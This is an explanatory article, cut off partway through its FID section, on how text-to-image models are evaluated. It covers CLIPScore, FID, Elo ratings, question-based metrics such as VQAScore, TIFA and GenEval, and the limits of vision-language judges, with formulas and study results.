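# Metrics for text-to-image models: CLIPScore, FID, PickScore and the choice of an independent judge

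## What a text-to-image metric is asked to measure

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL-E series, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a public ranking with releases up to September 2026, lists 165 models. Human ratings of generated images are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score an image or a set of images. Three of the most used are CLIPScore, which estimates how well an image matches its prompt; FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones; and PickScore, which predicts which image people would choose. Developers also train models to raise such scores, and which score should then judge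 the result is an open question.

### From prompt to image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models. During training, a network learns to predict the noise that researchers have added to ordinary pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure random noise and runs the network repeatedly, often about fifty times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step while the prompt guides the prediction. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different image on every run, so judging one image assesses only one of the many that the model could have produced.

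The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers. At each step the program makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and stretches the difference between them. *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how this setting distorts evaluations, gives the rule as

noise estimate = estimate without prompt + ω × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt),

where ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the program simply uses the prediction made with the prompt. At ω = 5.5, the study's standard setting for the model Stable Diffusion XL, it moves 5.5 times as far in the prompt's direction.

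Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. Ho and Salimans (2022) measured this effect in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, which introduced the method, using models that took a class label, such as a breed of dog, in place of a prompt. As they raised the guidance scale ω from 1.1 to 5, FID, for which lower is better, worsened from 1.55 to 26.22. Over the same range, the Inception Score improved from 66 to 260. This older measure is high when an image classifier confidently gives each picture a single label and the labels vary across the set. Each picture had become a clearer example of its class, but the pictures as a group had lost variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports a similar effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where measures of diversity typically fall as the guidance scale goes from 3.5 to 7.5.

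### Four qualities

Someone comparing two models may want to know whether the images match their prompts, whether they are well made, whether the set of images is varied and resembles real pictures, or whether people prefer them. The model that does better on one of these questions can do worse on another.

Three models are given the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere". The first returns a crisp studio rendering, but the cube is blue and the sphere is red. The second puts a red cube to the left of a blue sphere, but the edges are smeared and one corner melts into the table. The third gets the objects, colours and finish right, but sixteen runs produce nearly identical pictures, a fault that can't be seen in any one of them. Those sixteen pictures would also be a poor match for a reference collection of ordinary photographs, such as toy blocks on carpets and balls on lawns. Human preference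 depends on more than one of these qualities. People choosing between the first two pictures will probably split according to what they want the picture for, and their votes won't show the reason.

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested several of these questions separately when they compared the method behind DALL-E 2 with an earlier model, GLIDE. For photorealism, people saw two images and chose the more realistic one. For caption match, they also saw the caption and chose the image that fitted it better. For diversity, they saw two grids of sixteen images, all made from the same caption, and chose the more varied grid. They could also answer "Not sure" in each test. The stronger version of the new method beat GLIDE 70.5 percent of the time on diversity, 48.9 percent on photorealism and 45.3 percent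 on caption match, each give or take about three points, so a test of caption match alone would have favored GLIDE.

Changing GLIDE's settings could not remove the difference either. With its guidance scale at 2.0, GLIDE came very close to the new method on photorealism and caption match, but its images were still less diverse. The new method was weaker at matching a prompt much like the one above, "a red cube on top of a blue cube", where it had more trouble than GLIDE in giving each cube its own colour.

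More recent evaluations also separate beauty from prompt match. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, had experts judge the two independently so that one judgment would not influence the other. The experts had to name a winner on beauty but could declare a tie on prompt match, since two images may satisfy a prompt equally well.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest summary of such comparisons is the win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's image beats another's. The winner can be the image a person chooses or the one with the higher metric score.

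Win rates become unwieldy with 165 models, so leaderboards convert them into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the traditional procedure, A's rating changes after each vote by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. An unexpected win moves the rating more than an expected one. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a variant that fits all votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, and reports the result on the Elo scale. The evaluators vote without knowing which model made which image.

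On that leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is rated 1195 and DALL-E 2 is rated 542, with FLUX.2 [dev] fixed at 1000 as the reference point. By the formula, Sunburst should beat FLUX.2 [dev] in about 75 percent of votes, and DALL-E 2 should beat FLUX.2 [dev] in about 7 percent. Sunburst's six-point lead over its sibling model Flare means very little, since each rating has a 95 percent interval of plus or minus nine points. Artificial Analysis notes that these intervals may be slightly too narrow because the calculation assumes that votes are independent.

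Ratings also depend on who votes and what they vote on. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over its predecessor, MAI-Image-2.5, on the Arena leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 61 percent of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the gap is 45 points, or about 56 percent of votes.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

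An automatic metric needs some way to turn pictures and sentences into numbers that it can compare. It usually relies on an embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a text. The common measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Many programs first scale every embedding to length 1. The denominator is then 1, and the cosine similarity is just the dot product.

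Cosine similarity can compare a picture with a sentence only if both are represented as vectors in the same space. OpenAI's CLIP maps them into such a space with an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, giving an N × N table. Training raises the N values on the diagonal, which belong to true pairs, and lowers the other N² − N. With the team's batch size of 32,768, the table has more than a billion entries.

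In detail, write s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

which is small when the image's own caption is much more similar to it than the other captions in the batch. The constant τ, which training also adjusts, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A matching term asks the same thing of each caption across all the images, and the full loss is the average of both directions.

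This procedure does not assess whether a picture is beautiful or skilfully made. The loss depends only on differences between similarities within a batch, so it does not make a given similarity score, such as 0.3, correspond to a fixed degree of match.

### One image or a set

CLIPScore is a rescaled version of this cosine similarity, and PickScore comes from a version of CLIP trained further on human choices. Both score a single image with its prompt. To score a model, researchers average over many images. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced another preference score, used 1,000 image-prompt pairs per model.

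FID compares the statistics of many generated images with those of many real ones. Like any set-level score, it has no value for a single image, so it cannot help a user choose which of four images to keep. But it can detect a lack of variety that an average of single-image scores would miss, because sixteen copies of one good picture have the same average as sixteen different pictures that are equally good. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) makes this criticism of PickScore, whose developers considered images individually and left out diversity.

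### Checking a metric against people

Researchers validate an automatic metric by comparing it with human judgments in two main ways. Pairwise accuracy is how often, given two images made from the same prompt, the metric gives the better score to the one people preferred. Model-level agreement compares a human ranking of the models with a ranking by each model's average metric score. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

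A metric can do well on either test and badly on the other. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, show this with an invented example of two models, A and B, and three prompts. Each cell in the table gives the score of A's image, then B's.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human view | A far better | B slightly better | B slightly better | A better overall |
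| Metric X | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.55 |
| Metric Y | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.50 |

Metric X judges all three pairs correctly but still ranks the models wrongly, because its scores are not comparable across prompts. Metric Y ranks the models correctly even though it misjudges the two close pairs.

A metric can agree with people on more image pairs than other metrics do and still rank models less accurately. On the skill-based half of their prompts, Wiles and colleagues found that plain CLIP similarity agreed with people on 67.2 percent of pairs, compared with 53.2 percent for TIFA and 58.1 percent for DSG, two metrics that break the prompt into questions and have a model answer them from the image. The team then compared four image models on the prompts that human raters judged most consistently. Human ratings showed a significant winner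 in five of the six match-ups. CLIP reversed two of those five results, for instance placing Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Imagen, while TIFA and DSG reversed none. Part of CLIP's advantage on pairs may come from how agreement was counted, since a metric based on a few questions often gives two images the same score, and Liang and colleagues warn that ordinary accuracy penalises such ties.

Averaging over many prompts largely explains how a metric can often misjudge pairs of images but still rank models well. Suppose model A makes the better image for 70 percent of prompts, and a metric picks the better image only 60 percent of the time, with errors that don't depend on which model made the image. The metric will then pick A's image on 54 percent of prompts (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 2,000 prompts, that is about 1,080 wins to 920, a margin that chance would rarely produce. This is probably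 why the metric in *TIT-Score* (2025) agrees with people on only about 66 percent of pairs but has a correlation of 0.929 with the human ranking of models.

Errors that favour a particular model do not cancel in this way. If a metric overrates saturated colour and one model produces a lot of it, more prompts only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Liang and colleagues tested HPSv3, a preference model, against a beauty metric of their own design. The two performed similarly on pairwise comparisons. Excluding ties, HPSv3 was right 57 percent of the time and the new metric 61 percent. They differed much more in how well they ranked sixteen models. The new metric's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking, while HPSv3's had a correlation of 0.24, which is hard to distinguish from no relation at all with so few models.

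### Training, selecting and reporting

Which check matters more depends on what the score is for, and developers have three uses for one.

Teams can use a metric's score as the reward for fine-tuning a model. They start from a finished model, generate images for many prompts, score them, and adjust the network's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. They repeat this for many rounds.

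Developers can also use a metric for selection, without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the program generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two images scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten scores 1.54 above it, but generating ten images takes ten times as much computation as generating one. One version of DALL-E 2's method includes a best-of-two step, which generates two candidate CLIP embeddings for the image and keeps the one with the larger dot product with the prompt's embedding. Developers can select sampling settings in the same way. Before their human tests, Ramesh and colleagues searched for good settings using an automatic proxy for human judgments of photorealism, then used those settings for all three questions in the tests.

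Finally, they can report the score, as a mean PickScore in a paper or an Elo rating in a product announcement, and readers take it as evidence about the model. The program or group of people that produced the score is then the judge. The same score can serve in more than one of these roles. For example, *ImageReward* proposes its score both for comparing models and for selecting individual images.

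## CLIPScore: how it compares prompt and image, and what it overlooks

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric to grade captions that software had written for photographs. Developers of text-to-image models later used it to grade generated images against their prompts.

### The formula and its variants

With v as the image's embedding and c as the text's embedding,

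CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.32 gives a score of 0.80 and a cosine of 0.24 gives 0.60. Hessel and colleagues chose this factor to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1, because their cosines mostly lay between about 0 and 0.4. The scaling doesn't change which of two images scores higher. CLIPScore also sets any negative cosine to zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one.

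The original CLIPScore uses ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and puts the words "A photo depicts" before the text, which slightly improved agreement with human judgments. Later papers often keep the name but change the method. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPScore as the cosine similarity, without the factor of 2.5. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Some software multiplies the cosine by 100. An image with a cosine of 0.30 may therefore be reported as 0.30, 0.75 or 30, depending on the paper.

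A reader who knows the factor can divide it out. But another version of CLIP produces different cosines for the same image and prompt, and no formula converts one set into the other. Average scores also depend on which prompts are used. A score of 0.31 in one paper and 0.33 in another is therefore usually no evidence about which text-to-image model is better.

### How well it graded captions

CLIPScore compares a caption directly with the photograph, whereas older metrics compare it with several captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Hessel and colleagues first checked CLIPScore against 17,000 expert ratings of captions for 5,664 photographs. Its rank correlation with the ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.512, compared with 0.501 for the best older metric and 0.308 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap.

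A second test used 4,000 pairs of captions and counted how often CLIPScore picked the one that most people preferred. When one caption described the photograph and the other was wrong, CLIPScore picked the preferred caption 99.3 percent of the time. When people had written both captions and both were correct, the figure was only 56.5 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Another test used captions with a single noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2 percent of cases.

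CLIP might have done well because its training data, collected from the internet, already included the test photographs. To check, Hessel and colleagues gathered 250 personal photographs that had never been posted online, and CLIPScore still matched the majority's choice between two captions 86 percent of the time. It did much worse on news captions, at 65 percent, while METEOR, an older metric that uses the published caption as a reference, reached 93 percent. News captions name people and events that a reader can't verify from the picture. The researchers recommended CLIPScore for literal descriptions and advised against using it alone for news.

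### From captions to generated images

Those tests compare different captions for the same image, whereas evaluating a text-to-image model means comparing different images for the same prompt. The tests used real photographs, so the score never had to penalize defects such as a hand with six fingers. Images generated from the same prompt also tend to differ less than a right and a wrong caption do. Two models given "a red cube left of a blue sphere" will probably both draw a cube and a sphere, so the metric has to detect which object is red.

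CLIPScore is still somewhat useful for judging generated images. *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022) tested it on inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture to match a text prompt. Across 10,000 pairs of images made for the same prompt, CLIPScore scored the image with the higher human rating above the other in 68 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the type of prompt. The test excluded pairs with equal human ratings, which made it somewhat easier.

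Lin and colleagues report weaker results with a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one. Random scoring would give 50 percent. CLIPScore reached 60.6 percent on images from the same inpainting benchmark and 49.1 percent on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. The 60.6 percent is probably lower than the earlier 68 to 76 percent largely because AUROC compares images made for different prompts, and some prompts produce higher cosines than others whatever the image shows.

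### What it does well

CLIPScore needs no reference image, so it works for prompts describing scenes that nobody has photographed. It can score single images, and it is very fast. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, measured 14 milliseconds per image, against 500 for a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt match. At those speeds, scoring 10,000 images takes a little over two minutes with CLIPScore and about 83 minutes with the larger model.

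CLIPScore is also fairly reliable at catching a missing or wrong main subject. The noun-swap test suggests this, as does *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which found CLIPScore highly sensitive to captions that mention things absent from the picture. A model that draws a bicycle when the prompt asks for a motorcycle will usually get a lower score.

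### Word order, relations and attributes

CLIP's text encoder compresses a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and its training rarely requires it to preserve word order. The captions in a training batch mostly cover unrelated subjects. CLIP can match a photograph of a horse eating grass to its caption from the words "horse" and "grass" alone, because the batch almost never contains "the grass is eating the horse". Researchers call a model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words a bag of words.

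Winoground is a set of 400 puzzles that test whether a metric accounts for word order. Each puzzle has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A metric scores all four image-caption pairs and solves the puzzle only if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would solve 16.7 percent of the puzzles, and people solve 85.5 percent. Lin and colleagues found that CLIPScore solved 7.8 percent.

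Half of the puzzle directly resembles the evaluation of image models. For each of the two captions, the metric has to score the right image higher than the wrong one. Chance is 25 percent, and CLIPScore reached 11.5 percent. A metric can fall below chance if it often scores the same image higher with both captions, because it is then wrong about one of them. The score evidently depended more on the things in the picture than on how the caption arranged them.

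Results for individual skills are similar. CLIPScore solved 8.5 percent of the basic puzzles about spatial relations, 11.1 percent of those about actions and none of those about negation. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced much larger tests of relations, attributes and word order, on which several models similar to CLIP scored at or below chance. The 2023 robustness study found CLIPScore largely insensitive to the structure of a caption and weak on negation.

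The same weakness affects attributes. A picture of a blue cube and a red sphere contains every item in the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere", so a bag-of-words comparison gives it a nearly perfect score. CLIPScore solved 13 percent of Winoground's attribute puzzles. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the fault in the comparison between image and text, since CLIP does not behave like a bag of words within either one alone. The image embedding may therefore record which object is red, even though its cosine similarity with the prompt hardly reflects this.

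### Counting, long prompts and written words

CLIPScore is also poor at checking counts, for a related reason. In "five birds on a branch", the number is only one word among several, and a picture of four birds matches the rest. Web captions also seldom give careful counts, so CLIP probably had few good examples to learn from. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve metrics with human ratings of generated images. On prompts that ask for a number of objects, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.223, the lowest of the ten metrics that take the prompt into account. TIFA, a question-based metric, had the highest correlation, at 0.526.

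CLIPScore ignores the end of any prompt that is too long for CLIP's text encoder. The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is somewhat under 60 English words. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *GenEval 2* that it cuts off whatever follows. Two prompts that differ only after the cut have the same embedding, so any image gets the same score with both.

The effect of truncation depends on what it removes. Kamath and colleagues used short prompts that a language model had expanded, and the lost endings mostly described style. Real users' prompts can be far longer. The prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) come from a public voting site and average about 430 words, with around 30 requirements each. CLIPScore would compare the image with roughly the first seventh of such a prompt.

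Words written in an image can raise its CLIPScore. CLIP learned from web images that often contain text, and its image encoder responds to writing as well as to objects. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., OpenAI, 2021) showed that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple carried a paper label reading "iPod". An image model that printed the prompt across its picture would probably raise its CLIPScore in the same way, though by how much is unclear.

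### Strong models and malformed objects

CLIPScore separates strong models poorly. Riise and colleagues compared two sizes of the image model Infinity, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 200 prompts. The models' average CLIPScores were 0.71 and 0.73. If those scores include the standard multiplication by 2.5, the average cosine similarities differ by only 0.008.

CLIPScore's narrow range is a problem only because other influences change the score more than the quality of the model does. Multiplying every score by ten would widen the range without fixing this. When the researchers generated 54 images per prompt with the smaller model and kept the one with the highest CLIPScore, that model's average rose to 0.78. Selecting for favourable starting noise thus raised the score by more than three times the difference between the models. Pictures from strong models nearly always contain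 the things the prompt names, so they differ mostly in arrangement, the number of objects and finish, to which CLIPScore responds weakly.

CLIPScore can overlook malformed objects. The original version shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. A hand 100 pixels wide in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture shrinks to 22 pixels, less than the width of one patch, and an extra finger on it nearly disappears. Larger versions of CLIP use finer patches, but they are also trained on captions that rarely mention bad anatomy.

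The evidence on malformed objects is mostly indirect. When Riise and colleagues kept the one image out of 390 with the highest CLIPScore, the average CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.80, while the rating from a separate predictor of beauty fell from 6.06 to 5.83. That predictor measures general appeal, so the fall shows only that a higher CLIPScore doesn't always mean a better-looking picture. *DynEval* (2026) responds to this problem by training an evaluator to score prompt match and image quality together, because two images can match a prompt equally well but differ greatly in quality.

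### Asking a model about the image

Most newer checks of prompt match question the image. They use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a text and writes an answer. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, is the simplest. The program inserts the prompt into a template that asks whether the figure shows it, tells the model to answer yes or no, and records the probability of "Yes":

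VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question).

CLIP encodes the picture without access to the prompt, then compares the picture's vector with the prompt's. A vision-language model processes the picture and the words together, so a detail such as which object is red can change the answer. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85, the score is 0.85.

On Winoground, VQAScore solved 46.0 percent of the puzzles with a model that the team had trained for the purpose, and 29.8 percent with LLaVA-1.5, a public model of the time. CLIPScore solved 7.8 percent. On DrawBench, VQAScore's AUROC was 85.3 percent, against CLIPScore's 49.1 percent. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) also used the scores to select images, generating nine per prompt and keeping the top-scoring one. Selection by VQAScore raised human ratings of prompt match more than selection by CLIPScore or the other scores tested.

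TIFA and DSG take longer but give more detail. Both use a list of questions written by a language model, and the score is the share that the vision-language model answers correctly. For the cube and the sphere, the questions might be whether there is a cube, whether it is red, whether there is a sphere, whether it is blue, and whether the cube is on the left. DSG also records which questions depend on others, so if there is no cube, the question about its colour fails automatically.

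Such a list shows which requirement the picture missed, but its weak point is often the questions. For a prompt in which one person talks angrily on the phone while another sits happily, DSG generated the question "is the someone talking on the phone?", which doesn't establish who is angry. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80 percent of DSG's Winoground questions whose right answer was "No". With that model, DSG solved 15.5 percent of the Winoground puzzles, slightly below chance and about half of VQAScore's 29.8 percent. Using the probability of "Yes" reduces this bias, because a less probable "Yes" counts for less than a more probable one.

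### Comparisons on images with natural errors

Saxon and colleagues judged question lists less favourably. They assembled 165 groups of images, each built around one prompt, and sorted the images in each group by number of errors. In one subset, the errors are mistakes that image models made without anyone planning them. The team measured how well each metric ordered the images from fewest errors to most, with 100 as a perfect score.

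On the natural mistakes, CLIPScore reached 69.3. TIFA and DSG were each tested with seven vision-language setups, and only four of the fourteen combinations scored higher. The best, DSG with GPT-4V, scored 73.0 but used roughly a million times as much computation. Its lead over CLIPScore was larger across all the images, 79.6 against 71.4, but many of those contain errors that the researchers planned, which were probably more obvious.

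CLIPScore did even better on a second measure, which checks how far a metric separates images with different numbers of errors. On natural mistakes it scored 90.3, while no question list exceeded 80.5. This result deserves less weight. The measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the score distributions of two groups, regardless of which group scored higher. It also favors metrics that rarely give two images the same score. With one image in each group, any two different scores count as perfect separation, and two groups of three random scores would average 57. Since the groups were often small, CLIPScore's continuous scores had an advantage over the coarse scores of a short question list.

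The ordering result does not have this flaw. Saxon and colleagues note that their handling of ties, if anything, put CLIPScore at a disadvantage there. The result also fits the finding by Wiles and colleagues that plain CLIP similarity agreed with people on more image pairs than TIFA or DSG did. In early 2024, question lists answered by the vision-language models then available did not clearly beat CLIPScore on the errors that image models actually make.

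Kasaei and colleagues (2025) showed where each kind of check is stronger by computing rank correlations with human ratings for 2,400 images, separately for each of eight types of prompt.

| Type of prompt | CLIPScore | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | Best of twelve metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.772 (DA Score) |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.405 | 0.520 (ImageReward) |
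| Texture | 0.535 | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.701 | 0.734 (ImageReward) |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.369 | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.533 | 0.533 (VQAScore) |
| Position in depth | 0.315 | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.427 (DSG) |
| Actions and other relations | 0.439 | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.495 | 0.535 (HPS) |
| Number of objects | 0.223 | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.526 (TIFA) |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.638 | 0.638 (VQAScore) |

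DA Score also uses questions, in its case about objects and their attributes. ImageReward and HPS were trained on human preferences. CLIPScore never comes first in the table, and VQAScore does better than it on every type of prompt, though only slightly on depth. TIFA does worse than CLIPScore on texture and on all three kinds of relation, so choosing a question-based metric is not enough. The form of the question matters a good deal. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods of the same period, so these comparisons may not hold for current models. Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based scores cluster near 1, which makes it hard to tell the better images apart.

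### Object detection and GenEval's drift

A third kind of check uses an object detector, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. *GenEval* (2023) runs one on images generated from 553 simple prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. It counts the boxes to check a number and compares their coordinates to check a position. To check a colour, it masks the background and uses CLIP to classify the colour of the remaining object. It also reports the reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong count.

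When GenEval was released, its judgments matched those of human raters on 83 percent of images, and on 91 percent of the images where the raters were unanimous. After it had become a standard benchmark, Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments on images from eight models released between 2022 and 2025. For the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval rated 44.8 percent of images correct, and people rated 42.5 percent correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 75.4 percent and 93.1 percent. That gap of 17.7 points is much larger than the improvements of two or three points that papers often report on this benchmark.

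The detector had stayed the same while the pictures changed. It was trained on COCO, whose photographs usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it. When the 2025 model Bagel drew a dining table that people accepted, the detector missed it. Such errors affect some models more than others. GenEval scored Bagel above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 78.8 to 75.4, while people favored Gemini, 93.1 to 87.7.

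*EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way of steering image models during generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (83.7 percent) met the requirements. The audit can't give GenEval's overall error rate, because it covered only rejected images and used a model instead of human judges. But it agrees with the human study that the detector now rejects many correct images.

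### Newer questions and newer judges

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). Its score, Soft-TIFA, combines the two question-based methods. A template produces one question for every element, so none is left out, as can happen when a language model writes the questions. The program records the probability of the right answer to each question and takes the geometric mean. If a prompt has three elements with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.45, because one low value reduces a geometric mean more.

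Using Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model from 2025, Kamath and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.5 percent against human judgments for Soft-TIFA, 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. They did not include CLIPScore in the comparison. Part of the improvement over earlier results must come from the vision-language model, since even the old TIFA method did well with it. Soft-TIFA also ranked the eight image models almost as people did, misplacing only FLUX.1-dev. However, its scores were too high. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people found that 31.0 percent of that model's images satisfied the whole prompt.

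Vision-language judges drift as well. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Qwen models, and each agreed well with people about image models older than itself and less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less accuracy, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer in an unfamiliar style of picture. The team expects it could still drift over a longer period.

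Easy prompts also make strong systems hard to tell apart. Ban and colleagues scored eleven leading image systems on DPG-Bench, an older question-list benchmark, and all scored between 0.894 and 0.970. On the team's own long prompts, the same systems scored between 0.523 and 0.855 with the same judge. In a separate test, the judge's answers matched a human annotator's on 93 percent of 1,810 questions, which works out to about two disagreements for a prompt with 30 questions. When another language model wrote the questions, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. As with CLIPScore, rankings from one setup are more trustworthy than scores compared across setups.

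### What vision-language judges misperceive

An image judge's reliability depends on how accurately it perceives images, and current vision-language models still make elementary visual mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Across all the models, errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent, and miscounted objects for 23 percent. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one.

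*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. The benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, at least, overstates how often a judge will be wrong in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that some model had already failed. The kind of mistake matters more here than the number. In the human study for GenEval 2, image models drew objects and attributes well but struggled with counting, spatial relations and actions. Vision-language models are also least reliable on counting and position, so a judge is likely to err on the requirements that separate strong image models.

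Longer reasoning does little to fix this. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, the share of tasks it consistently solved rose by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only 3.1 points in vision.

Some researchers add a second judge instead. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a study of self-improving image models, reports GenEval 2 scores from the official Qwen judge and from InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. A second judge helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and Kelly and colleagues found considerable overlap in models' mistakes. In one set of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong, while the other three caused few errors.

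## FID: what it compares, and what its features miss

Unlike CLIPScore and the question-based checks, FID scores a whole set of images and does not use the prompts. Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and it is still widely used. *M3-Score* (2026), for instance, calls it the most often reported metric in medical image synthesis.

### From two sets of pictures to one number

FID starts with Inception-v3, a network that Google trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as breeds of dog. The program drops the network's last step, which picks the class, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that feed into it as the picture's embedding. Researchers often embed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. For text-to-image models, the real set is usually 30,000 captioned photographs from COCO.

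For each set, the program computes the mean μ, a list of 2,048 averages, and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries that records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. It then treats each set as a multivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and calculates the Fréchet distance between the two. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, give the formula as

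FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where r stands for the real images, g for the generated ones, Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the exponent ½ for the matrix square root. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are. The second is zero when the covariances are equal and grows as they diverge. Together they give the smallest average squared distance that the points of one bell curve would have to move to form the other.

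If each image had only one number, with mean m and standard deviation s, the second term would be s_r² + s_g² − 2 s_r s_g, and the formula would reduce to

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)².

Suppose the number has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real photographs, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 in generated images. FID is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

With many uncorrelated numbers, FID is the sum of such terms. Correlations also affect it. For example, two numbers might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but a correlation of 0.6 in the real images and −0.6 in the generated ones. FID is then 0.8, even though neither number differs between the sets when examined alone.

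### Detecting a loss of variety

The formula penalises a generator that repeats one good image. In the one-number example, suppose that image's number is exactly 5, the real average. The first term is 0, but the generated images have no spread, so FID is (2 − 0)² = 4, which is worse than the 1.25 of the imperfect but varied generator.

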